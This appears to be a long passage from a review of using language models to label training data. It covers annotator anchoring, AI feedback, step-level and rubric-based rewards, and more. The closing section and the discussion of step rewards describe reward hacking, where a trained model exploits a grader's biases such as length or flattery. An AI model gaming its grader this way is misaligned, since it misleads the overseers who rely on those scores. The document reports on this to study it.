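This arrangement depends on the model's confidence scores. A well-calibrated model is right on 95% of the labels to which it gives 95% confidence. An overconfident model is right less often than that, so a rule that keeps every label above 95% confidence will keep too many wrong ones. If all the scores are too high by a similar amount, their order is unaffected and the project can still send the lowest fifth to people. This doesn't help if the model is as confident in its wrong labels as in its right ones. The 2,000 items sent to people would then be no harder than the rest, and the 8,000 kept labels would have an error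 rate of 7.4%. Even if people made no mistakes, 5.9% of all labels would be wrong. An audit of 400 kept labels would find about 30 errors instead of 12, so the project should set its cut-off from audited labels rather than from the model's scores.

Agreement between models is an alternative to confidence scores. Yi (2026) used it in *Double Triangle Annotation* to transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906. Two models from different companies read each page, the system accepted a field if they agreed, and a person settled the rest. Yi ran two such systems side by side and had a reviewer resolve the remaining differences between them. The models' agreement settled more than 85% of 13,595 fields. In a test on one page, about 0.3% of the words in the final version were wrong.

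Yi's calculation assumes that the models make mistakes independently. If two models each get 10% of yes-or-no items wrong and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of items. But if all the mistakes fall among the hardest fifth of the items, where each model is right only half the time, both will be wrong on 5%, and the system will accept those labels without review. Nakamura and colleagues' results suggest that difficult texts are often difficult for every model. Shared mistakes are less of a problem in transcription, because two models that misread a name will usually misread it differently.

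Disagreement can also help people improve labelling instructions rather than individual labels. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used disagreement between models to decide where experts should contribute to the instructions. Models revised the instructions with a small amount of expert input, and the revised instructions outperformed a version that experts had written by hand. Asking experts to edit or check the revisions directly was probably not the best use of their time.

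### Correcting an average

An audit can also correct a statistic calculated from model labels. Prediction-powered inference, a method that Nakamura and colleagues credit partly to Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), adds the average difference between human and model labels on a random sample to the model's average on all the items:

estimate = mean model label on all items + mean (human label − model label) on the audited items

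Suppose the model marks 30% of 10,000 comments as abusive. People label a random sample of 400 and mark 104 as abusive, while the model marks 124 of the same 400. The human rate is 5 percentage points lower than the model's on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 comments is 25%.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 26%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. If the person and the model disagree on 36 of the 400 comments, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what 900 human labels would give without the model. The more closely the model's labels match the human labels, the more precise the corrected estimate is. If they match poorly, the corrected estimate is still unbiased but no more precise than the estimate from the human labels alone, and possibly less precise.

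The method needs a random audit. Auditing only the items that the model was unsure about would give a misleading difference, unless the calculation allowed for how they were chosen. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. It corrects the average but not the 10,000 individual labels, so it helps to measure the quality of a training set but not to repair it.

Baumann and colleagues tested related corrections for studies that look for an effect. The corrections reduced false positives to the expected level, but raised the chance of missing a real effect by up to 60 percentage points. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of the hypotheses with no true effect gave a false positive, compared with 30% to 40% when the researchers mixed human and model labels without a correction.

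### Inferring the reasoning behind ratings

Human ratings of essays or chatbot answers, like preference labels, usually come without reasons. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct those reasons. They gave a reasoning model each item with the rating instructions and had it write 16 reasoning traces, each ending in a rating. They kept the first trace whose rating matched the human one. They did this for eight kinds of rating, including the complexity of short stories, the quality of translations and the helpfulness of chatbot answers.

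The researchers then fine-tuned a small model to produce both the trace and the rating. They measured its agreement with people by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put all items in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.197 to 0.281. Ignoring ties, this means the model ordered about 64% of pairs as people did, up from 60%. Fine-tuning on the ratings alone gave 0.191, slightly worse than no fine-tuning. For ratings of how engaging a story was, however, training with traces reduced tau from 0.275 to 0.048, perhaps because there were too few good examples.

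Zhang and colleagues also used the traces to write more detailed rating instructions for models they could not fine-tune. Across four such models, average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and the models also agreed more with one another.

These gains don't show that the traces resemble what the raters thought. A model that chose ratings at random on a five-point scale would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time, so a match is weak evidence about the reasoning before it. The small model also already wrote out its reasoning before answering, and training it to give only a rating may have suppressed this useful behaviour, which would also help explain the gain over training on ratings alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing raters several traces and asking them to choose the one closest to their own thinking, which would take much less effort than writing one.

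## Experiments on annotators who see a model's suggestion

In most of the comparisons so far, people and models labelled the same items separately. Many projects instead show people the model's label and ask them to correct it. This saves work if the model makes few mistakes and people notice them. The risk is anchoring, the tendency to settle on or near a suggestion seen before judging.

### Correcting machine tags

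The practice is older than language models. The Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English, gives each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Early in the project, Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990), in *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, tested whether annotators should tag words by hand or correct the output of a tagging program. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts of about 2,000 words by hand, then corrected the program's tags in four others. The 1993 article by Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz gives these averages:

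| | Tagging by hand | Correcting the program |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per 1,000 words | 44 | 20 |
| Disagreement between two annotators | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| Errors, compared with a reference version | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Correcting suggested tags took less than half as long as tagging from scratch and left fewer errors. The task was largely mechanical, because written guidelines settled most tags. The guidelines didn't cover a symbol that stood in for formulas in one scientific text, and the annotators tagged it differently. Excluding that text lowers their disagreement when correcting to 3.5%.

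The design somewhat favoured correcting. Everyone did the correcting second, and they had practised it for 15 hours but tagging by hand for only 6. The corrected texts may also have been easier, since the program's tags differed from the reference on 7.8% of words in them and 9.6% in the texts tagged by hand. Annotators reduced the 7.8% to 4.0%, removing about half of the differences. In 1993, Marcus and colleagues said the improvement was from 9.6% to 5.4%, but in the original report those figures are for the texts that people tagged by hand.

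Disagreement fell by more than errors did, which suggests that annotators who corrected the program's output shared more of their mistakes. Two annotators who are each wrong on 4.0% of words would disagree on about 8% if they never made the same mistake. These annotators disagreed on only 4.1%, so they shared roughly half of their mistakes, compared with a third when tagging by hand. Agreement is a less reliable sign of quality when everyone starts from the same machine output, because an error that both annotators fail to correct counts as agreement. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* cites this experiment in suggesting that the usual figure of 97% for human agreement on these tags may be too high.

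### Suggestions on a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggestions on a task with much more room for judgement. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and 410 crowd workers made more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about vaccines and life during the pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism" and "unmet community needs", and could give an excerpt several labels or none. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

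A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list of "suggested tags" below the text, the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form. The researchers also repeated the first form with labels from Llama 3.1, and with 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

They had expected suggestions to make people faster, but this didn't happen:

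| New York excerpts | Average seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54.3 |
| GPT-4, labels already highlighted | 66.2 |
| GPT-4, list of tags | 78.0 |
| GPT-4, list with a note about AI | 78.8 |
| Llama, list of tags | 91.1 |

In the Boston material the average time rose from 72.2 to 84.4 seconds with suggestions. Part of the increase may come from an extra question, since aided annotators also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. The times therefore don't show that suggestions slow people down, but they also don't show a large saving like the one in the Penn experiment. A linguist who corrects tags can pass quickly over the right ones, whereas someone who takes a list of suggested themes seriously still has to read the excerpt and consider each theme.

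Aided annotators felt more confident and said that they understood the community's concerns better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they hadn't stopped reading. But they moved a long way towards the model's labels. This table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also gave, depending on how many of the five had to agree:

| Annotators who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
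|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting usually removes individual mistakes, but it can magnify the model's influence when annotators all see the same suggestion. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of choosing a label unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three of five choose it rises from 32% to 84%.

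The shift also changed what the data seemed to show. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, which made it the rarest of three personal motives for getting vaccinated. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, the same number as for "getting back to normal".

These results don't establish that the aided labels were worse. Agreement among unaided annotators was low to moderate, and they may have overlooked themes that the model identified. The experiment has no independent record of what the speakers meant. It also tested only crowd workers, and Schroeder and colleagues left open whether people who know the subject would resist the suggestions more.

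### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Labels made with a model's help can also inflate that model's score if a project uses them to evaluate it. Researchers often measure performance with the F1 score, which is twice the number of labels that the model and the people share, divided by the number the model gave plus the number the people gave. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when Schroeder and colleagues compared its answers with unaided labels, and 0.79 when they compared the same answers with labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score for its own unchanged answers rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

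A small example shows how this happens. A model and a group of people each apply a certain label to 20 of 100 texts, but only 10 of these texts are the same. Another group then sees the model's labels. It accepts 7 of the 10 labels that only the model had given, and leaves out 5 of the 10 that only the first group had given:

| | Unaided people | People who saw the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Texts the model labelled | 20 | 20 |
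| Texts the people labelled | 20 | 22 |
| Texts both labelled | 10 | 17 |
| Model's F1 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

If the unaided people were right about every text, the second group made 12 mistakes and the model's true score is still 0.50. If the model was right about every text, its true score is 1.00. The measured score is 0.81 in both cases, so a project can't use it to work out which case is closer to the truth.

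The score for "health education and support" rose the most, from 0.20 to 0.76. The score of 0.20 suggests that the model understood the label differently from the annotators, and someone who had only the aided labels would have missed this. Labels influenced by one model may also inflate another model's score. Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's, compared with 0.44 against those of unaided people.

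In *Divide, Cache, Conquer (2025)*, two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, and their agreement with the model was between 70% and 80%. The researchers also tried having them label without seeing the model's output, but then returned to the first method for another 160 texts. When annotators can see the model's labels, their agreement is not an independent test of the model. Such a test needs at least a sample of labels from people who haven't seen the output and aren't consulting a model themselves.

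### Critiques that point to errors

A model can also help by pointing out possible errors and leaving the judgement to the annotator. In an early test in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found 50% more flaws than people who saw none. When a person had planted a flaw in the summary, critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%.

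McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on faulty code. The reviewers were contractors from the group that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience of Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the aided version, the form already contained CriticGPT's comments, which reviewers could delete, edit or add to.

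In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reviewers who saw CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. Their reviews covered serious bugs more completely than unaided reviews did, and other contractors preferred the aided reviews more than 60% of the time. The aided reviews also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than unaided ones, though fewer than CriticGPT's own. Reviewers sometimes labelled answers wrongly after reading about a bug that didn't exist.

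A critique is easier to check than a bare label because it identifies a particular line of code and what is wrong with it, and a programmer can run the code to test it. Annotators have no similar test for whether a speaker was expressing "resilience, connection, and hope".

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of these cases. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates the effect of reading a critique, because the reviewers who saw critiques were given only answers in which the critic had flagged a problem. Some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism.

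The researchers assumed that finding more bugs would lead to a better model, but didn't train one to test this. They acknowledged that critics might introduce "new consistent biases" into the labels, which could make training worse.

### When the suggestion is wrong

The value of human review depends mainly on what people do with wrong suggestions. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted errors to study this. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had in fact chosen the figures themselves. How often people caught an error depended on its type:

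| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented value, such as swapped digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Value that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The task had objective answers and the definitions were at the bottom of every screen, but people still missed most of the errors that required applying a rule rather than comparing two numbers. Only 21% correctly handled another table, where the suggestion was right but recognising this required knowing two ways to measure emissions from electricity.

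A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference, and neither did the quality of the first three suggestions. Half the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These annotators rejected fewer suggestions, including fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but Beck and colleagues found no difference in accuracy once they controlled for annotators' characteristics. Every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many errors came from anchoring.

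People with a negative attitude to AI were more accurate because they overlooked fewer errors. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. Suspicion is less useful when the model is usually right. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 labels right, an annotator who fixes 50 of the 100 errors and spoils 45 correct labels increases the number of correct labels by 5. A more suspicious annotator who fixes 70 errors and spoils 90 correct labels reduces it by 20.

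*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a decision experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. People who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The way the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

Expertise seems to help annotators only somewhat when a model's suggestion is wrong. *AI Knows Best? (2025)* compared tutors with crowd workers on decisions about tutoring. When an AI label was wrong, the crowd workers were also wrong 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. People who saw no suggestions were wrong significantly less often on the same questions, so the labels caused some of these errors. Adding a written explanation to the label made people rely more on wrong advice, and the tutors then no longer did significantly better than the crowd workers.

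### Changing what annotators see

One proposed remedy is to show the suggestion only after the annotator has made a first judgement. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used this method at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators decided what short sentences in 11 languages revealed about the speaker, such as age group or diet. A senior expert later reviewed some of the cases where a model disagreed with the annotator, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

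The researchers introduced this order as a precaution, partly because of Schroeder and colleagues' results. They didn't test whether it reduced anchoring, which would have required a second group that saw the suggestions from the start. The idea has some support from experiments on other tasks, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites some in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance on AI advice.

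The method also lets researchers measure the model's influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI (2025)* describes what they can count when they record a judgement before and after the advice. Suppose an annotator's first answer differs from the model's on 200 yes-or-no items, and a reference shows that the model is right on 120 of them. If the annotator switches to the model's answer on 90 of those 120 and on 40 of the other 80, the suggestions correct 90 labels and spoil 40. Researchers can't measure reliance from items on which the first answer matched the model's. They can also use the first answers to evaluate the model without circularity. The disadvantage is that annotators have to do the whole task before they get any help, so the method doesn't save the time that the Penn annotators saved.

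Suggestions can still be useful at the second stage. In the cases that Gao and colleagues rechecked, the original annotators were rarely wrong when they marked an attribute as present, but for most attributes they missed many cases, often about half. One annotator, for example, overlooked that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests a vegetarian speaker. The share of missed cases is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately chose many items on which the model and the original annotators disagreed.

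Another proposal is to show two conflicting outputs, so that neither looks like the default. Yi gave this as an advantage of the system for transcribing French medical directories, in which a person checks a field when two models disagree. On the test page, one pair of models got 8.7% and 4.4% of words wrong, and a person working from their outputs reduced the error rate to 3.0%. For the other pair, the error rates were 6.9% and 14.1%, and a person reduced them to 0.8%. No group saw a single output or worked unaided under the same conditions, so the effect on anchoring is unknown.

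Two options can also both be wrong. One entry on the page contained the name "Taibout", broken by a hyphen at the end of a line. One model read it as "Taitbout" and another as "Taihout", and the person chose "Taitbout". The print was unclear, so anchoring may not have caused the error, but choosing between two readings can draw attention away from a third.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest direct test. Crowd workers saw a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had low confidence. The workers' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but the 5.3-point gain where the model was wrong was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 37.7%, which is less than one question below the workers' score on the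 122 test questions. Both answers came from the same model, and two different models might give people more useful alternatives.

Showing annotators evidence without a verdict has better support. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had a model search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a rating with a confidence level. They then tested ten ways of showing parts of this output to people checking facts in chatbot answers. Ratings, explanations and confidence levels led people to rely on the model too much. Search results and quotations alone helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

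In this comparison, people rated only the 280 of 1,918 sentences on which the model was least confident, and the model rated the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when people saw the evidence, 89.3% when they worked unaided, and 87.7% for the model alone. The benefit faded as the raters gained practice. Eventually even the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that included the model's verdict made people less accurate than they were unaided.

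## Training on model judgements instead of human ones

How closely a model's labels match people's does not always predict how good a model they will train. Researchers have tested this directly by training models on each kind of label and comparing the results, using judgements of whole answers, single steps and separate criteria in a rubric.

### Judgements of whole answers

The AI company Anthropic made the first well-known attempt to replace human preference labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful and tried to make it harmless without any human labels of harm. People supplied about ten written principles (the "constitution") and a few examples.

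In the first stage, the model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. It then criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, repeating both steps several times. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on a mix of these choices and human labels for helpfulness.

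Crowd workers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm. Part of the improvement may come from a change in what people asked for, as well as from the new source of labels. Crowd workers had rewarded the earlier assistants for evasive replies to harmful requests, but the researchers now told evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The method also makes such changes easier, since a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes, while a new goal for human labels may mean collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

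*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) isolated the effect of the labels' source more cleanly. The researchers trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 on pairs of answers labelled either by people or by the large version. The order of the answers can sway a model, so the large version judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results. If it gave answer A a 70% chance of being better when A came first and a 40% chance when A came second, the label gave A a 55% chance.

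Human evaluators then compared the trained models with each other and with the starting model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning:

| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels, against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| AI labels, against human labels | 50% | 52% |

On the first two tasks, the differences between training on human labels and training on AI labels were not statistically significant. On a third task, evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

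The labelling model didn't have to be larger than its student. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, the trained model still won 68% of comparisons with the starting model. In another version, the labelling model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. This raised the figure to 74%, and it avoids relying on preference labels that go out of date as the student changes.

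These were short, everyday tasks, and the human labels came from ordinary annotators, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can replace an expert's judgement of a difficult answer. The 2026 review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* still gives summaries and dialogue as examples of tasks where AI feedback can match human feedback. It leaves open how far the labelling model's biases pass into the trained model. Developers have adopted the method anyway. DeepSeek, for example, has used a model to make preference pairs.

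### Choosing who labels each comparison

Lee and colleagues also trained on human and AI labels together and found no improvement over human labels alone. A mixture may work better if people label the comparisons where their judgement adds most. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Hybrid Preferences* on 10,000 comparisons that both people and a model had labelled.

The researchers trained reward models on many different mixtures of human and model labels and measured their performance. They then fitted a model that predicts this performance from the characteristics of the comparisons that people labelled, such as the subject or complexity of the prompt. For a new dataset, the router searches for the allocation with the highest predicted performance. If moving 100 safety questions from model to human labelling raises the predicted score by 0.4 points, and moving 100 simple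 factual questions raises it by 0.1, the router sends the safety questions to people first.

On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the chosen mixtures of human and model judgements did 7–13% better than either source alone. The gain was only 2–3% when the reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks. Human judgements helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or moderate safety concern.

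The judge for uncertain cases can also be a model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, presented in 2025, proposes using a fast reward model trained on human preferences for most answers during reinforcement learning, and a slower reasoning model where the first is uncertain. Human judgement then enters only through the original preference labels. The 2026 review also describes a statistical method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with guarantees about when it recovers people's preferences.

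### Human judgements of single steps

Uesato and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison between rewarding final answers and rewarding reasoning steps, using primary-school mathematics problems. Both methods led to similar rates of wrong answers, although Lightman and colleagues report that rewarding steps needed less data. Rewarding steps also reduced the number of right answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning.

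Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4, harder problems and many more labels. At first, annotators saw several possible next steps and labelled each one positive, neutral or negative. If all were negative, annotators could write their own. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or a neutral one if none was positive.

This was slow because solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made little progress, or kept going wrong and needed constant human correction. After about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total, the researchers stopped asking people to write steps. Annotators instead labelled complete model-written solutions up to the first negative step. The researchers did this to use annotators' time better, and did not test whether human-written steps taught a model less.

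They also mostly chose solutions that ended in a wrong answer but had a high score from the current reward model, so each of these contained at least one mistake that the reward model had missed. In a simulation, labelling solutions chosen this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling random ones. Only 13% of the solutions in the second phase reached the right answer, but 74% of the labelled steps were correct.

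To test the reward model, the researchers had it choose among many attempts at each problem. It chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 attempts at each, the methods compared as follows:

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on step labels | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Most common answer | 61.3% |

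The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison is imperfect. A fair one would have required many more human labels, so the researchers used their large reward model to label identical data for smaller ones. Step labels again gave better results, at every size of dataset. The paper's best-controlled evidence for step labels therefore comes from model-made labels. Small amounts of step labels did about as well as large amounts of final-answer labels, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two.

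The language model that wrote the solutions stayed the same throughout. The scores show that step labels make a better judge, but they don't measure how much a model improves when trained using that judge.

Lightman and colleagues also argue that rewarding sound steps is safer than rewarding only the result. A model rewarded only for the result can get there in any way, including by exploiting a weakness in the check. Rewarding steps trains the model to follow reasoning that people have approved and can read. Safety measures often make a model less capable, which discourages developers from using them, but here the safer method also gave better results. The researchers didn't know whether this would hold outside mathematics. The argument also requires a reliable judge of steps, because a model can learn to exploit a faulty one.

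### Step labels without annotators

*Math-Shepherd*, by Wang and colleagues (2023), labelled each step by counting how often a model's continuations from it reached a correct answer, instead of using human annotators. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, used a recent version of this method to train a model that writes tests for faulty programs. They sampled eight continuations after each step and labelled the step positive if their success rate was at least 90% of the rate before that step.

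In the divisibility problem from the first section, step 4 contains the first mistake. If 7 of 8 continuations from step 3 reach the right answer but only 1 of 8 from step 4 does, the success rate falls from 87.5% to 12.5%, about 14% of its previous value, so step 4 is labelled negative. A rule that accepted any step with at least one successful continuation would have labelled it positive.

But eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true success rate is 75% both before and after a correct step, the measured rate will be lower after the step about 39% of the time. Under the 90% rule, a drop of even one success out of eight makes the step negative. Gan and colleagues reduced such errors by having another model judge each step and keeping only the solutions where the two methods agreed on every step.

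They also guarded against exploitation by awarding points for good steps during reinforcement learning only if the finished test exposed the bug and predicted the correct output. The model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks in one benchmark, compared with 25.9% for the best earlier method. The training included a second new technique, so step labels may explain only part of the gain.

A mathematical proof has no final answer to compare, so counting correct endings doesn't work. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) instead used Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Versions of Anthropic's Claude wrote proofs as numbered English sentences, each paired with a formal step. The models received no feedback from Lean, because with it they would have repaired the mistakes that the researchers wanted to label.

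Lean then checked the formal steps. Sentences before the first failure were labelled correct, and the failing sentence and everything after it were labelled incorrect. A formal step can fail because of a coding error even when the mathematics is right, so another model examined each failure, tried once to repair the code and discarded cases where it considered the failure purely formal. This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, without human annotation.

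The researchers trained the same small model for the same number of updates, either on these labels or on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. They then tested how well it found errors. The scores below are percentages, but each test uses a different measure:

| Test | Before training | Human labels | Lean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs from the same source as the Lean data | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
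| Hard2Verify (difficult proofs) | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| ProcessBench (short solutions) | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| PRMBench (finding the first error) | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| IMO-GradingBench (olympiad proofs) | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |

The model trained on human labels did better on short solutions, which resemble the ones that Lightman and colleagues' annotators had seen, while the model trained on Lean labels did better on proofs. The advantage on proofs may come from training on proofs rather than from using Lean. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that they can't separate the two explanations, which would require human labels for the same proofs. The practical gain was modest. When choosing from 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the model trained on Lean labels picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the model trained on human labels and 32.4% for a random choice.

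Lean checks formal steps exactly, but the label on the English sentence can still be wrong. Claude Opus 5 read 47 proofs that the process had marked as faulty and found no error in 20. After the researchers removed the kinds of failure that were mostly formal, Claude still considered 13 of 30 sampled steps sound in each of the two most common remaining kinds.

For many tasks, no program can check a model's steps. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and had another model, QwQ-32B, label 109,664 of its steps as good or bad. Unlike Lightman and colleagues, they also labelled the steps after a mistake, because a model can recover from a failed search with a better query.

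The research team checked the labels on 50 attempts and agreed with 84% of them. This figure covers all kinds of step together and isn't corrected for chance. A separate check, in which Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps, shows large differences between kinds of step. One step had no valid label, and the other 499 gave these results:

| Kind of step | Number | Agreement between the models | Kappa |
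|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning | 50 | 56% | 0.12 |
| All | 499 | 81% | 0.61 |

The two models agreed on 56% of reasoning steps, hardly better than the roughly 50% expected by chance. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that judging whether a thought adds anything useful is subjective. Reasoning made up only 0.5% of the steps in their training data, so the poor labels probably did little damage. They could do more in a model trained mainly to reason, because such steps would make up most of its data.

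Without the step labels, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 34.5% to 32.7%. The benefit depended on the labels' weight. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the share was 31.4%, which is lower than with no step labels. The researchers compared the weights on the same five benchmarks they used for their main results, so the reported gain may be somewhat too high.

### Expert rubrics as rewards

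An expert has to write a rubric only once, and a model can then use it to grade every answer, with the weighted score as the reward. Reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could read. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the model being trained wrote 16 answers each time it was given a question, and the medical set had about 20,000 questions with an average of 7.5 criteria each. One pass through a set of that size means grading about 320,000 answers, which takes about 2.4 million judgements on individual criteria. Data companies now pay experts to write rubrics, although models wrote most of the ones in that paper.

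One of its questions concerns a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because rapid correction is risky. In shortened form, the rubric is:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Essential: applies the formula correctly | 1.0 |
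| Essential: recommends about 150 units at first | 1.0 |
| Important: explains why the first dose should be partial | 0.7 |
| Important: shows how to get 780, then notes the smaller dose | 0.7 |
| Important: uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 |
| Optional: explains what the blood values mean | 0.3 |
| Pitfall avoided: mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 |

Suppose an answer correctly calculates 780 from the patient's values and recommends giving the full amount. It meets the first and fifth criteria and scores 1.7 out of 5.3, or 0.32, despite being dangerous. If the grader overlooks the part about the smaller dose and also credits the fourth criterion, the score rises to 0.45. Training compares answers to the same question, so it still discourages this answer as long as better ones score higher.

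The researchers compared several kinds of training on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. They trained a small model on 3,500 of its prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Model's rating out of 10 | 23.9% |
| Model's rating out of 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
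| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' rubrics did about as well as a model's when the model had a reference answer to work from. The paper gives no margin of error, so the 1.1-point difference means little. Expert knowledge still helped, since rubrics written without a reference answer did 3.9 points worse. But experts seem to have contributed more through the criteria, or through answers that a model turned into criteria, than through answers for the model to copy.

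The experiment's design favours rubrics in two ways. HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of rubric used in training, and one model, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training answers and the test answers. Training with rubrics beat training with a simple rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on multiple-choice science questions, where a grader has little to judge.

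Arora and colleagues (2025), who created HealthBench, found that their GPT-4.1 grader agreed with physicians better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. This is good evidence that a model can grade ordinary answers, but weaker evidence that it can grade answers during training, when the model being trained is rewarded for finding answers that the grader gets wrong.

### Models that learn to exploit the grader

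*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

grader's score = true quality + bias + random error

A grader's random errors largely cancel out over many answers, but a bias doesn't, because the grader consistently gives extra credit for some feature, such as length, flattery or self-praise. The model scores higher by adding that feature, whether or not its answers improve.

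In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at the data company Scale AI measured how much of an apparent improvement was real. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then regraded the answers. These models matched human graders about as well as human graders match one another.

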